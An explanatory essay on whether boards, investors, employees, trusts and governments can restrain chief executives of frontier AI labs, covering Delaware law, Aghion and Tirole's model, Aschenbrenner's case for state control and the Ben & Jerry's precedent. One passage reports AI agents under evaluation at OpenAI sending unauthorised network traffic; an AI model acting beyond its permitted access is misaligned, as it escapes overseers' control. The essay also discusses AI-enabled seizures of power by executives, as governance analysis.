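# Can boards, investors and employees restrain the chief executive of a frontier AI lab?

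## What restrains a company's chief executive

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. A chief executive runs the lab from day to day, and a board of directors oversees the chief executive. If the chief executive wanted to release a dangerous system, withhold one from everybody else, or use one privately, then directors, investors, employees or, at some labs, the trustees of a special trust might be able to prevent it. A private check is any power these people hold to stop, correct or remove a chief executive. How well private checks work bears on who should control advanced AI, because part of the case for government ownership or direct command is that nothing inside a company can restrain its chief executive.

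Release is the best documented of the three decisions, but even there the checks on the chief executive are not clear-cut. According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), an internal group at OpenAI assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate then decides whether the model is safe enough, though a committee of the company's nonprofit parent can order a halt. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate at Anthropic for deferring to the board on such questions. Private use is even harder to see from outside. A lab can use an unreleased system for its own research, including research on the next system, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that no governance of this internal use existed at the time.

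### What the chief executive decides and what the board decides

Formally, the board has nearly all the power. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who do. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that the board's decisions include setting long-term strategy and hiring and firing executives, while some major transactions also need the stockholders' consent.

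A company's bylaws and its board's resolutions set each officer's duties, and no statute lists what a chief executive may decide alone. A chief executive therefore has whatever authority the board has delegated. *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the lawyers Michael Peregrine and Robert Louthian and the governance scholar Charles Elson, describes the chief executive as the board's delegate, whose performance the board has a duty to monitor.

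Directors leave most, if not all, execution to managers, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call*. At a lab, execution would normally include deciding which training runs to start, who works on them and what to tell the directors. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions. Earlier decisions, such as which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor, can make the release inevitable before anyone votes on it.

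Directors have a fiduciary duty to put the interests of the corporation and its stockholders ahead of their own. Delaware law divides this into a duty of loyalty and a duty of care. The duty of loyalty forbids self-dealing and having the company break the law for profit. It also requires directors to make good-faith efforts to ensure that the company has policies for obeying the law and that senior managers follow them. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves and to critically read what management gives them. Courts generally intervene over a breach of this duty only for gross negligence, and a company's charter can exempt directors from paying damages for it.

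Courts also defer to directors' business judgment. If most of the directors have no conflicting interest, and they decide carefully and in good faith, a Delaware court will not second-guess the decision, even if it turns out badly. This protects a board that dismisses its chief executive over a safety worry, but also one that looks into the worry and decides to do nothing. So the law lets directors restrain a chief executive but seldom requires them to. If a reckless release would break no law, directors who approved it after a careful discussion would have little to fear from a court.

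### Shareholders' votes

Shareholders cannot give the chief executive orders, because only the board has the authority to manage the business, according to an Open Casebook text for law students. But they can change the board, which can then replace the chief executive.

The Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* and the sections after it set the default rules for electing directors. Stockholders elect directors every year, each share carries one vote, and the candidates with the most votes win. An unopposed candidate can therefore win with a single vote, unless the company has adopted a stricter rule. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can also remove directors without giving a reason, but they normally need one if the directors serve staggered terms.

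A company's charter can give some shares more votes than others. This arrangement, called multi-class stock, lets founders raise outside money and keep control. Suppose a founder holds 10 million shares with ten votes each, and the public holds 90 million shares with one vote each. The founder owns a tenth of the company but casts 100 million of the 190 million votes, about 53 per cent. If the founder is also the chief executive, the directors depend on the person they oversee to keep their seats.

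Charters can also reserve board seats for one class of stock, and then only that class can remove without cause the directors it elected. These structures can be complex. Anthropic's filing to go public, for example, created five classes of common stock and offered one of them for sale, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

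There is a reasonable case for giving founders extra votes. Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, notes that Warren Buffett and Alphabet's founders used such power to fund decade-long investments that succeeded, but that it entrenched failure at many other companies. At an AI lab, the power that lets a founder ignore investors impatient for revenue also lets the founder ignore those worried about safety.

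### Companies with a purpose besides profit

Some labs have changed the board's purpose or who chooses its members. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* gives directors wide discretion, because any informed and disinterested decision satisfies this duty unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the duty, not the public the company promises to benefit. Those suing must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. For a company worth $500 billion, going public would lower the threshold from $10 billion of stock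 to $2 million, allowing far more stockholders to sue.

A nonprofit parent is a charity or similar body that controls the operating company and typically picks its directors. The parent has no stockholders, and its own directors owe their duty to its mission, even one as vague as benefiting humanity, as Peregrine and his co-authors observe. Such arrangements long predate AI. The Robert Bosch Foundation is funded by dividends from the Bosch group, but a separate trust casts the votes attached to the foundation's shares, which INSEAD Knowledge describes as a way to prevent conflicts with the group.

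The trustees of a purpose trust pursue a stated purpose instead of managing property for named people. An ordinary trust's beneficiaries can go to court if the trustees misbehave, but a purpose trust has no particular beneficiaries. Delaware's statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, fills this gap by letting the trust's terms or a court appoint an "enforcer". By default, a person with only a general public interest in the purpose cannot ask the court to appoint one. If the trust holds a special class of shares, its trustees can elect some of a company's directors. The trustees may also choose their own successors, which *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, compares to the way a nonprofit hospital's directors choose theirs.

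A nonprofit parent or a purpose trust can act as a mission guardian, a body that lacks the usual investor's stake and can override investors to protect a company's stated mission. But the legal form may not change what a lab does. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compared an ordinary corporation (Google's parent, Alphabet), a public benefit corporation that began as a nonprofit (OpenAI) and a public benefit corporation with a trust (Anthropic). She concluded that all three end up favouring financial interest when tensions arise. She attributes this to the cost of building AI, which makes every lab return to investors for money regardless of its charter.

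### What employees can do

Employees as such have no vote on the board or the chief executive, but they can speak up, refuse work or leave. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, in September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives", while another researcher there, Evan Hubinger, stayed and said publicly that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Solving it would mean ensuring that AI far more capable than humans does what people intend.

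Employees' refusal to do a task works best when the employer has agreed beforehand to allow it. Any worker on a Toyota production line may pull a cord to stop the line, and nobody may punish the worker for it. Without a rule like that, when one engineer refuses a task, the company usually gives it to another.

Employees have more power when many threaten to leave together, because much of a lab's value lies in what its staff know. They can direct that threat at the board as easily as at the chief executive. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* survey, suggests that other groups around a private AI company may threaten its mission more than shareholders do, though corporate lawyers have spent decades designing protections against shareholders.

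### Formal and real authority

A board can hold every legal right it needs and still not be in charge. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, gave economists a way to describe this. Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority is effective control over the decision, whoever holds the right. They meant the distinction to apply to boards and management, among others.

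In their model, a board and a chief executive face several possible projects, and neither knows at first how any would turn out. Each tries to find out, and the board succeeds with probability *E* and the chief executive with probability *e*. An informed board picks the project it likes best. An uninformed board facing an informed chief executive does better to approve whatever the chief executive proposes, since its own guess could be much worse. The chief executive therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, even though the board's legal rights never change. If *E* is 0.3 and *e* is 0.9, the board gets its own choice 30 per cent of the time and the chief executive decides 63 per cent of the time. In the other 7 per cent, neither knows enough to go ahead.

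Several things lower *E*. A board learns less about each matter when it has too much to oversee or has to decide in a hurry. The more the board trusts the chief executive to share its aims, the less it gains by checking. When several overseers share the benefit of checking, each may leave the work to the others. And when the chief executive's aims are far from the board's, a chief executive who fears being overruled is better off withholding information, which may leave the board with less information when it most needs it.

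The board rubber-stamps the chief executive's proposal in the basic model because the chief executive's favourite project is assumed never to be bad for the board, only second-best. That assumption matters a great deal for dangerous AI. Aghion and Tirole add that if one project would do real damage, even an uninformed board can use its formal authority, by withholding approval until the chief executive produces evidence that rules that project out. The board must be able to verify this evidence, so a board that can check test results itself, or has someone independent to do it, is in a much stronger position than one that must take the chief executive's word.

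A hypothetical lab has seven directors and 800 technical staff. On Monday the chief executive asks the board to approve the release of a new model by Friday, ahead of a rival's launch. The directors may lawfully refuse. Their information about the model comes from a twelve-page summary by the chief executive's team, and Delaware law protects them if they rely on it in good faith. One director has heard that a test went badly and asks for the raw results, which would take three weeks to review. The chief executive would resign rather than wait, and a competitor has offered jobs to anyone who follows. If the board refuses and 600 of the staff leave, the board keeps full legal control of a company that has lost most of its technical staff.

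Directors are held back by the harm that using their power can do, as well as by poor information. Aghion and Tirole also consider a principal who is harmed by overruling an agent, and who does so only when letting the agent carry on would harm her more. Similarly, if refusing a release would set off a walkout that destroys more than the directors think refusing would save, they will approve the release even after reading the raw results.

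### Four tests of a private check

A check can restrain a chief executive only if the overseer learns of problems in time, can order a stop, is independent of the chief executive, and keeps its power under pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues set similar conditions for control: information, authority, independence and time. Outsiders can judge only roughly whether a check meets these conditions because, as the legal scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker, companies do not have to make very much public about their governance.

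Even people inside a company can find it hard to learn about a problem in time. In May 2026, engineers at OpenAI noticed some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents under evaluation, but they did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A board that waits for management to report a problem learns about it later than the engineers do.

Rosenbacke and colleagues do not count recommending a halt, requesting a delay or publishing concerns as having the power to stop. By that standard, a board has this power and most employees do not, though a large enough group of employees may get its way without the authority to give orders.

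Overseers' independence depends on who can dismiss them and who pays them. Directors elected by a founder's votes are in a weak position to dismiss that founder. Trustees who choose their own successors are in a stronger position, but they may still depend on the company for information.

Lasting under pressure is the hardest of the four to judge in advance, because an unused power looks the same on paper whether or not it would hold. Rosenbacke and colleagues would treat a stop authority that nobody has used or tested as "a claim, not a fact". Using a power does not prove that it will hold either. OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he was back within days.

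## Arguments that private checks fail without public power

Altman's return lent support to two different proposals for outside control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024, argued that the US government would have to take charge of the most advanced AI. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had dismissed Altman, argued that governments should regulate the labs. None of the three trusts a lab to restrain its own chief executive, but Aschenbrenner's case for state control also depends on an assumption about how well anyone could restrain the state.

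### Aschenbrenner's government project

Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicts superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, by about 2030. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he argues that superintelligence will probably make the entire US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of a few months could decide a war. A chief executive who controlled the leading system would have military power that only states have now. Aschenbrenner finds it quite plausible that such executives "would have the power to literally coup the US government" without their employees' help, because AI would be doing most of the employees' work.

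He writes little about company governance. Labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested", he says, presumably thinking of OpenAI in November 2023. But he would object even to a board that worked, because he does not want either "random nonprofit boards" or a chief executive in charge of the equivalent of a nuclear arsenal. Directors who passed every test of a private check would still be a private group deciding how to use a weapon. Better corporate governance could therefore answer his complaint about effectiveness but not his complaint about legitimacy.

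Aschenbrenner argues that the government would add a chain of command from elected leaders down to the people operating the system. He calls this argument Burkean, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who preferred long-tested institutions to newly designed ones. The US military could already seize power if it wanted to, but Aschenbrenner credits the constitution, the courts, and norms such as generals' refusal of illegal orders with keeping the government's power in check for hundreds of years. He also answers people who see a handful of independent labs as a useful counterweight to the state, pointing out that nobody tries to restrain the government's use of nuclear weapons by letting private companies keep their own arsenals.

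The government could control the labs by directing their work, without having to own them. Aschenbrenner expects something closer to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He expects the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* observes that "nationalization" is a slippery word for such arrangements. Aschenbrenner notes that private companies make components for nuclear weapons but may never possess an assembled one, so his plan would leave more in private hands than the nuclear precedent does. He would also have the Senate confirm the project's key officials, because the Manhattan Project was kept secret even from the vice-president.

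Aschenbrenner thinks regulation might be enough if AI developed slowly, but he expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and the situation changes every week. He imagines officials who see ambiguous signs that the next system may be unsafe and want to delay its training by three months, but then hear that China has stolen the current system and is racing ahead. He compares making such a decision to fighting a war, and thinks a bureaucracy that spends years agreeing on safety standards could not handle it.

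Much of his case would hold even if private checks worked well. He doubts that any private company could protect its models from a determined Chinese espionage effort, and he says that security alone is almost enough to make a government project necessary. A better board would not make a lab's models harder to steal. Evidence about boards and trustees can therefore weaken one of his premises, but it cannot settle whether he is right about the project.

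He himself is not confident that a government project would be competent, and he says almost no one has worked out how its checks and balances would operate.

### Later arguments for state control

For *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises on AI and national security, interviewed over 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and constitutional lawyers. They worry that automated research could leave a lab's most advanced work in the hands of a few people, or even one. A researcher told them that at OpenAI, that one person might eventually be the company's president, Greg Brockman.

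Dozens of people in government and in labs also told the Harrises that some labs use their policy teams to filter what officials learn. Researchers said they want to share their concerns with the government but their employers do not allow it. If that is right, officials depend on management for their information, as directors do.

Unlike Aschenbrenner, the Harrises also worry about one-person control within the state. They write that a political appointee running the project might end up with more power than any leader in history, and that the constitution's separation of powers was not designed for that. So they ask how many people should have to approve a major decision, and who should test whether the chain of command has been compromised. They want overseers to talk directly to the project's researchers, who would have legal protection for whistleblowing and a duty to report problems.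 If a system became persuasive enough, no team member would be allowed to use it alone.

Harris and Harris drew some of their ideas about checks from nuclear weapons, where base commanders or similar personnel can in some circumstances hold delegated authority to launch. A superintelligence project would likewise have to decide beforehand which decisions a small group may take on the spot and which must go to someone answerable to voters. Harris and Harris admit that checks slow the project down and that secrecy limits how many people can know enough to apply them.

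They say that an American project is "much more likely" than one controlled by the Chinese Communist Party to develop superintelligence with public oversight and limits on any one person's power. But an American project could easily be better than that and still restrain its leader less well than a regulated private lab would.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what would happen if the US government took direct control of developing AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at every cognitive task. Hastings-Woodhouse identifies seven safety features to reduce the risks, which suggests that government control would not make the project safe by itself.

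Others argue for state ownership on different grounds. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that "can't be left in the hands of oligarchs". This resembles Aschenbrenner's complaint about legitimacy, and a stronger board would not resolve it while the same people owned the company. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* argues on economic grounds that if investors decide the two companies cannot earn an adequate return, the government should turn them into public agencies that provide AI as a public good. This argument does not depend on whether anyone can restrain a chief executive, so it would apply equally to a lab with excellent governance.

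### Toner and McCauley's case for regulation

Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that if any company could have governed itself while building advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI, which had a nonprofit board with a mission to benefit humanity and the power to dismiss the chief executive. But they concluded that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (quoted in Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

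This argument rests on one company, and it is not obvious that profit caused the problem there. According to The Decoder, Toner and McCauley also wrote in the article that Altman's "long-standing patterns of behaviour" had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols. If his conduct was the problem, a different chief executive or a board with its own sources of information might have fixed it, and other labs could be fine. Their conclusion needs profit to be at least a large part of the explanation, because every lab that has to raise billions of dollars would then have the same problem.

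In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) gave the US Senate a fuller account of how the pursuit of profit undermines safety. Labs need enormous sums for chips and data centres, and they compete to launch first and to hire the best researchers. There is no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is, so nobody can say how much testing is enough. At some companies, the launch date determines how much safety work gets done. Even an honest chief executive would face these pressures, so they are a better argument for regulating every lab than any claim about Altman's character.

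Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined OpenAI's board after the dismissal, replied in *The Economist*. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* reports that they cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which rejected the idea that any AI safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman. Toner does not really dispute this. She says the board dismissed Altman because he was not consistently candid with it. So the reply does little to rebut the claim that the directors could not oversee someone they did not believe. It does show that the episode is weaker evidence than it might seem about whether a board could stop an unsafe release, since the directors were not trying to stop one.

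McCauley returned to the problem of information in a deposition played in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports her saying that she was "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure when she joined the board in 2018, because its designers had meant it to resist investor pressure. But the structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, and the directors came to have "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board had formal authority but was unlikely to be informed.

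Most of Toner's proposals to the Senate would give outsiders better information. Labs would have to disclose how they test their models, how they use them internally and what incidents occur. Independent auditors, perhaps licensed by a federal authority, would check material that a company could not safely publish. Employees would have clear legal channels for raising concerns that existing whistleblower law does not cover. She also wanted more technical staff in government, more research on measuring AI, and clearer liability rules that would give a careless lab more to lose.

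The measures on this list would mainly help overseers learn what labs are doing. None would let an official halt a release or remove a chief executive. Toner presented them as light-touch groundwork, and urged Congress to develop stronger oversight that it could bring in as AI advanced. She was still emphasising knowledge a year later, as interim head of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. In *Helen Toner on the AI risk "you could not really talk about"*, a 2025 Axios interview, she said Congress could simply call in executives and ask what they were building and how they were testing it. She added that labs' policy teams often seem to think differently from their own researchers, much as the Harrises had heard.

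Other supporters of regulation want stricter controls. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reports that a former OpenAI safety lead wants "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before frontier models are released. Toner has been warier of such controls. In August 2023, she helped run two workshops on whether governments could license frontier models, and the organisers concluded that licensing was not feasible, at least then.

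Verfassungsblog (2026) argues that product rules such as the European Union's AI Act cannot regulate decisions made inside a lab, and that safeguards for how labs govern themselves should not depend solely on the labs' goodwill. A regulator that examined only finished products would miss a chief executive's private use of an unreleased model.

The two camps use different nuclear comparisons. Aschenbrenner compares superintelligence to a nuclear weapon, which no American company may own. The former OpenAI safety lead compares labs to nuclear power plants. Companies own most of the plants in the United States, but a federal regulator can shut them down. The power-plant comparison holds only while the regulator has more power than the plant's owner.

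### The missing premise

Even if private checks fail, it does not follow that the state should take control, because that would give the same power to someone else, such as a president or a presidential appointee. Aschenbrenner's argument also requires that public checks would restrain this person better than regulation and private checks together could restrain a chief executive. Regulation belongs in the comparison because the state can regulate the labs without taking them over.

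Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts much of the first step but not the second. Bolt (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* that Amodei is uneasy about private control but would rather have companies and government govern AI jointly than leave it to government alone. He has an obvious interest in that position, but it is consistent.

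Better public checks might not be enough either, because a state project that merged the labs could do more harm if misused than a single lab could. In an invented example, the chief executives of two equally powerful labs each try once to misuse their AI. Regulation and private checks together stop half of such attempts, and each successful attempt does one unit of harm, so the expected harm is 2 × 0.5 = 1 unit. The labs are then merged under one official, who also tries once and whom public checks stop 60 per cent of the time. If the merged project can do twice as much harm as one lab, the expected harm falls to 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 units. If it can do three times as much, because no rival lab is left to resist it, the expected harm is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 units, which is more than from the two separate labs despite the better checks.

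Aschenbrenner supports the missing premise with the long record of American institutions, which is real evidence, since no company's governance has been tested for nearly as long. But the record is harder to rely on in the future he predicts. If a chief executive could do without employees, a president might be able to do without the generals who refuse illegal orders. And if events move too fast for regulators, they probably move too fast for courts and congressional committees. Aschenbrenner could answer that an officer can refuse an order immediately, without waiting for a hearing, but this is a good answer only as long as the project still needs the officer.

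Toner (2025), in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, criticises the assumption, long common among people worried about AI safety, that fewer leading projects would be better and one might be ideal. She sees why people hold it, since a few projects can coordinate more easily and are easier for outsiders to oversee. But she thinks that avoiding catastrophe by massively concentrating power would not count as success. Most plans she has heard for a good outcome involve one project winning, and their proponents usually put off the question of what happens next.

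In a September 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, she called this the "Then what?" question. She said that small groups with great power have historically been bad for everyone else, and that anyone who thinks concentration is necessary should be thinking hard about how to undo it. She did not claim to have a solution, and pointed out that strict regulation can also concentrate power by making it hard for new companies to compete with the biggest labs. She described her view as more pessimistic than either side's, because she doubts that either concentrating AI or spreading it as widely as possible would work.

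Regulation also rests on an unstated assumption, that the state can still make a lab obey. Fines and court orders work because the government can enforce them. A chief executive with the power to overthrow the government could ignore a regulator as easily as a board, and by then it would be too late for the government to take command of the lab. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another in capabilities. She also warns that the leading company could gain unprecedented power, particularly if there is an intelligence explosion. While the labs stay close, a chief executive who defied the state would face rivals with comparable AI, and regulators would have time to acquire the power to stop a lab. If one lab were about to pull far ahead, the government would have a much stronger case for taking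 command of it, but there would also be a much greater need for someone who could restrain whoever took command.

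## Arguments for trusts, foundations and investor vetoes

Supporters of private checks share the worry about chief executives but think a company's own structure can address it. Anthropic and its lawyers want people with no financial stake in the company to choose most of its directors. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) see the appeal of this but warn that such people can do great damage, and they want investors to be able to remove them.

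### The case for mission guardians

In 2023, Anthropic explained the reasoning behind its new Long-Term Benefit Trust. An ordinary company's directors answer to its stockholders and are often paid in shares, so they have strong reasons to put stockholders' money first. Customers, workers and suppliers can protect themselves by bargaining for better terms, but the general public has no contract with the company and cannot charge it for the harm from pollution, a banking crisis or a dangerous AI system. Economists call such effects on third parties externalities. Anthropic thinks ordinary corporate governance serves the public less well as externalities grow, and that AI may create larger ones than any earlier technology or industry.

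Governments usually deal with externalities by passing laws. But according to Morley and colleagues, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, the company's founders believed that the laws and norms constraining other powerful technologies did not yet constrain AI companies. A trust can start work before a legislature passes a law. If slow legislation is the reason for having a trust, good regulation would make one less necessary, so this argument is closer to Toner's than it first appears.

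On this view, even founders who sincerely promise to put safety first may give way a few years later, when a rival is about to launch and investors want a return on billions of dollars. Founders can make the promise more credible by giving up some control in advance. A public benefit corporation's directors may weigh the public's interests against profit, but stockholders still choose them. Anthropic therefore created a class of stock that only the trust may hold and that lets the trustees, who have no financial interest in the company, elect directors, eventually a majority. Anthropic calls the result "a different kind of stockholder", one that gives directors a reason to weigh the public's interests as the law already allows.

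Anthropic intended the trust for rare, extreme events. It did not expect the trust to interfere in everyday commercial decisions, where it thinks safety and profit usually go together. The trust could, for example, make sure the company's leaders have a reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, even if a competitor gets to market first.

Trustees with no stake in the company have one less reason to favour profit, but that does not give them a reason to work hard. A trustee who spends a month studying a safety report earns nothing extra if the report matters. By Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, this weak incentive leaves more real authority with the chief executive. The trustees therefore need some other motive, such as conscience or reputation, and Anthropic's argument relies on choosing people who have one.

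Anthropic also faced a conflict between binding itself and being able to correct a mistake. It called the trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to recommend it to others. So it allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority grows as the trust gains power, because Anthropic expected that by then it would have more experience and the stakes would be higher. Morley and colleagues describe this provision as a failsafe that protects stockholders, while Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch".

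### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's are the only three companies Fried and Reiter have found that combine profit-seeking investors with self-appointed guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit. Ben & Jerry's became known for its progressive politics. By 1999 its shares had fallen almost 50 per cent from their peak, and in 2000 the consumer-goods group Unilever bought it.

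To get the deal, Unilever agreed to an 11-member board on which it would fill only two seats. The nine independent directors would choose their own successors, and only a majority of them could have one of the nine removed. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in any way it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand.

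For two decades the directors and Unilever kept their disputes private. The directors say that in 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever dropped the plan after they objected. If that is right, a board that appoints its own members restrained a chief executive without a public crisis, presumably at some cost to Unilever.

The crisis came over Israel, where Avi Zinger had made and sold the ice cream under licence since the late 1980s. In July 2020 the board told management to plan to end sales in Israeli settlements beyond the country's 1967 borders. Zinger kept selling there, and Fried and Reiter think he had little choice, because Israeli law forbids a company to refuse customers because of where they live. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of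 2022.

The announcement added that the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had that sentence included against the board's wishes, and the board told NBC that the statement did not represent its position. Every employee, including whoever ran the website, reported directly or indirectly to the chief executive, so the directors could not control what the company said about the licence, even though they had formal authority over it.

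More than 30 US states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel, and at least half a dozen ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. New York's fund held $111 million of Unilever stock, less than a thousandth of the company's roughly $150 billion market value. Zinger sued, and other plaintiffs brought class actions in Israel and the United States. Unilever's shares quickly lost almost $10 billion in value.

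It is unclear how much of that loss the directors caused. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time, and the headline of an article they cite for the fall gives rising commodity prices as the cause. They also mention that Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement in September 2022, but the headline of the Reuters story they cite links his departure to a "GSK debacle" and the arrival of an activist investor. The boycott clearly cost Unilever money and caused it a great deal of trouble, but $10 billion is a poor estimate of the damage.

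Unilever overrode the directors in June 2022 by settling Zinger's lawsuit. It transferred to him what he needed to run the business in Israel and the territories, including the Hebrew trademarks and the right to register Arabic ones. Zinger, who as a licensee had needed Ben & Jerry's consent to renew, now owned the business and could sell the ice cream there indefinitely.

The directors sued Unilever in July and settled in December. Unilever agreed to pay $5 million in two instalments, for human rights and humanitarian groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. It also promised to buy from a Palestinian almond collective, and in 2023 fixed the amount at $2 million a year for at least ten years. An arbitrator found in March 2024 that Unilever had reasonably rejected Mittal's first choice of recipients, and the board sued again that November.

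By then Unilever had decided to spin off its ice-cream brands. The new owner, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, became independent in December 2025. The Spokesman-Review's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* reports that Unilever kept 19.9 per cent of it. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years and applied the limit retroactively, which made Mittal and two others ineligible. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Six of the eight directors left, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026), and the two who stayed had links to the parent company.

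The former directors have had limited success challenging the changes in court. In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth (Insurance Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). He held that the merger agreement gave the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). They may still challenge the new eligibility rules. By the end of the month Ben & Jerry's had three new independent directors, with backgrounds in fields such as civil rights and environmental justice (Mirza, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*, 2026).

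### Why guardians might need an investor veto

The usual criticism of mission guardians, which Lévesque shares, is that they will do too little because the company needs investors' money. Fried and Reiter, who describe guardians as "agents without principals", agree that this can happen but argue that guardians may also do too much. Benefit to society is much harder to measure than profit, so a company can reward directors for profit, but no pay scheme can steer guardians towards their mission. If guardians also choose their own successors, nobody can dismiss them for pursuing that mission badly.

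Guardians like these may both harm investors and set back their own cause, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". The directors of Ben & Jerry's said selling ice cream in Israel was inconsistent with the company's mission, and their decision led to a permanent Israeli business that they could not close. Fried and Reiter suggest the directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power, or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. They see the same pattern at OpenAI in November 2023, when the directors put investors' money at risk by firing Altman. He came back, most of the directors left, and prominent safety-minded researchers eventually left to found competitors.

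An investor veto is meant as a deterrent. Trustees who know that investors can remove them will push the company some way towards its mission but avoid anything most investors would strongly oppose. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried says he would expect guardians to back off if investors really disliked a plan. He and Reiter do not think investors would use the veto when humanity was actually at risk, partly because investors would fear public criticism or government intervention. If so, the veto would mainly restrain guardians who were being unreasonable.

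This is the weakest step in the argument, because investors may disagree with the guardians about what counts as an unacceptable risk. Suppose a lab is worth $500 billion and delaying a release by six months would cost it $10 billion. The release might cause a disaster that would wipe out the company and do $10 trillion of damage to everyone else, and the delay would remove this risk. Investors can lose only what their shares are worth, so on purely financial grounds they favour the delay only if the chance of disaster is above 2 per cent. For society, the delay is worthwhile if the chance is above about 0.1 per cent. Between those figures, guardians who do their job properly would be acting against investors' financial interests. Many real investors would care about the wider damage because they also have other shares, and families, but a fund manager who expects to lose clients after a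 bad quarter may not.

Anthropic's designers wanted the investors' veto to become harder to use as the technology became more powerful. This fits the commitment argument, since investors will be most tempted to overrule the trustees when a release is worth the most. By Fried and Reiter's reasoning it is a drawback, because trustees who control a larger and richer company can do investors more harm.

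Fried and Reiter admit that an investor veto would substantially reduce guardians' ability to protect society, and say they do not know whether OpenAI's guardians should be fully insulated from investors. Their advice is mainly for people deciding whether to buy shares. They also doubt that guardians at one or two labs would do the public much good, because other labs would pursue any profitable project that a lab with guardians gave up. This objection is strong for releases, which rivals can match, but much weaker if the worry is a chief executive who uses a system privately to gain power, since preventing that at even one lab would be worthwhile.

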